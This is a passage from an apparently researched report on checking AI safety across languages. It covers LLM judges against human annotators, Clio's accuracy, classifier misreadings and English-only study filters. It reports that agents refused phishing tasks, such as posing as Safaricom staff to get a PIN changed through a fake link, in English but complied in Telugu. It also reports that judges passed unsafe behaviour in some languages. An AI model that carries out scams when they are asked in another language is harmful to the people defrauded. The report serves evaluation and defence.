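The standard for human labels also differs between languages, because different teams did the labelling. The Korean team compared 239 pairs of labels, each for the same task in English and in Korean. In 50 pairs the agent passed only in English, and in 9 it passed only in Korean. The agents may have behaved worse in Korean, or the people who labelled the Korean transcripts may have been stricter. Seah and colleagues acknowledge that some annotators readily marked a transcript as impossible to assess, while others forced a pass or fail.

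The human labels may also not have been fully independent. The judges' verdicts were "available as a reference" to the annotators, though the organisers kept them off the main annotation sheet to avoid influencing anyone. If some annotators looked at a verdict first and were swayed by it, the disagreement rates are too low and the judges are worse than they appear. If some teams looked more often than others, that would also distort the comparison between languages.

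The Farsi team tested consistency more directly by looking for cases in which people gave an agent's behaviour the same label in different languages but a judge did not. The larger judge was inconsistent in this way in 5% of cases and the smaller one in 15%. People had rated the behaviour as unsafe in 70% of the larger judge's inconsistent cases and 41% of the smaller judge's. In those cases, the judge approved unsafe behaviour in one language and flagged it in another.

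In one such case, from the Telugu team, the task was to pose as a sales agent and give a customer a phone code for a payment. Both agents did it in both English and Telugu, and the human annotators failed them every time. The smaller judge gave a fail in English but a pass in Telugu. In a similar task, the agents had to pose as staff of Safaricom, a Kenyan phone company, and ask a customer to change the PIN for their mobile money account through a fake link. Both agents refused in English but complied in Telugu, so a company that tested only in English would have missed this failure.

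Many of the judges' errors had little to do with language. The judges classified a task to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. In another case, a judge noted that an agent had started a harmful task but still recorded the result as an outright refusal. Seah and colleagues conclude that the judges were generally more lenient than people, but they were stricter on some tasks. In Japanese, one judge passed an agent about 14 percentage points more often than people did on malicious tasks, and about 29 points less often on tasks with hidden instructions. The gaps in English were larger, at 16 and 40 points. Averaging over both kinds of task would partly hide these errors, because they run in opposite directions.

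The Telugu and Farsi teams suggest adding a small safety classifier called Granite Guardian, which flagged at least 96.5% of the prompts they tested in each category. They probably tested only malicious prompts, since 96.5% matches 28 out of 29, and the set of tasks about sensitive information contains 29 malicious ones. A program that flagged everything would have scored 100% on such a test. To find out whether the classifier is useful, the teams would also need to run it on harmless requests in Telugu and Farsi.

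### Clio's results by language

Clio, Anthropic's system for grouping conversations by topic, was more than 92% accurate in all 15 languages tested. That seems much better than the judges' results, but identifying a conversation's topic is much easier than deciding whether an agent has behaved safely. Clio's artificial test transcripts are also unlikely to contain many misspellings, regional slang or sentences that switch language halfway. Tamkin and colleagues warn that the model that summarises real conversations may misunderstand slang and miss sarcasm.

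Some of the errors that Clio revealed in Anthropic's safety classifiers were similar misreadings. The developers suggest that the classifiers wrongly flagged CVs because the personal details in them resemble those in attempts to track someone. The classifiers also wrongly flagged Dungeons & Dragons statistics, which contain violent words but no violent intent, as any player would recognise. They missed some translations of explicit content, which shows that a request can look like ordinary language help even when the text to be translated breaks the rules.

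Tamkin and colleagues compared the classifiers' results with Claude's ratings, but this comparison can't reveal mistakes that both make. If both miss a Swahili euphemism for suicide, for example, both will rate the conversation as harmless.

Comparing flag rates between languages would be another sensible check, but it has to account for topic. Tamkin and colleagues found that conversations in Japanese and Chinese were more likely than others to discuss elderly care. Different flag rates for Japanese and English could therefore reflect what people talk about rather than how accurate the classifier is in each language. If 2% of English conversations about relationships were flagged and 8% of Japanese ones were, someone fluent in both languages should read a sample of each.

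### What English-only checks leave out

Researchers often avoid these difficulties by excluding languages other than English. Moore and colleagues dropped non-English logs from their study of delusional conversations. When Hicke and Tomlinson checked their labeller on WildChat, they could skip conversations that weren't in English. Phang and colleagues restricted their analysis of ChatGPT to English, and the person who checked Sharma and colleagues' labeller rated only English conversations. These choices are reasonable, because a guess from someone who can't read the text would be worse than no label. But the error rates these studies report apply only to English.

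Suppose 1,000 conversations contain a suicidal statement, 800 of them in English. A labeller catches 90% of the English ones but only half of the others.

| | Contain the signal | Found | Missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 800 | 720 | 80 | 90% |
| Other languages | 200 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 820 | 180 | 82% |

A check on only English conversations gives a recall of 90%, not far from the true figure of 82% across all languages. But it would not show that more than half of the missed people wrote in another language, or that their risk of being missed was five times that of people who wrote in English.

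Leaving out other languages also changes the mix of subjects. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's Indian data, 88.6% of conversations that delegate a task were in English, compared with 68.7% of expressive ones. At these rates, if an analyst starts with 200 expressive and 800 task conversations and keeps only those in English, about 137 expressive and 709 task conversations remain, and the expressive share falls from 20% to 16%. The pattern was the same in the other three countries, with Portuguese as the main language in Brazil.

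Most of this gap exists because expressive conversations cover different topics. Among conversations on the same topic, the typical gap was less than one percentage point, though it was about 10 points for emotional struggles and self-worth in India. Errors in language detection could also affect these figures. But an English-only filter removes the conversations whatever the reason for the gap, and a safety team's most important reading includes those about emotional struggles.

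### Finding someone who can read it

The obvious solution is to hire fluent readers, and the Kenyan team in the joint exercise recommends investing in annotators who speak Swahili. Swahili is one of the most widely spoken languages in Africa, so a lack of speakers is unlikely to explain the shortage of annotators. Hiring is difficult for a company because each language may supply only a little work, at unpredictable times.

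In the earlier triage example, a labeller flagged 11,335 users, which we took to be one week's queue. If 0.5% of them write in Telugu, that is about 57 people, or less than five hours of reading at five minutes each. But a message about a plan for tonight can't wait for a reader who works only on Thursdays. Keeping one Telugu speaker on duty for all 168 hours of the week would cost $8,400 at $50 an hour, or nearly $150 per flagged user, compared with about $4 if the reader were always busy. Sharing readers between companies or paying them to be on call would cost less, but both make it harder to train people on a rubric and keep the conversations private.

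With a single reader, there is also nobody to check the labels. In the joint exercise, one person labelled the Telugu transcripts, another reviewed the labels, and the two discussed their differences where they could. This catches some mistakes, but the reviewer has already seen the first person's labels, so their agreement is weak evidence of how consistently two people would label the same transcript independently.
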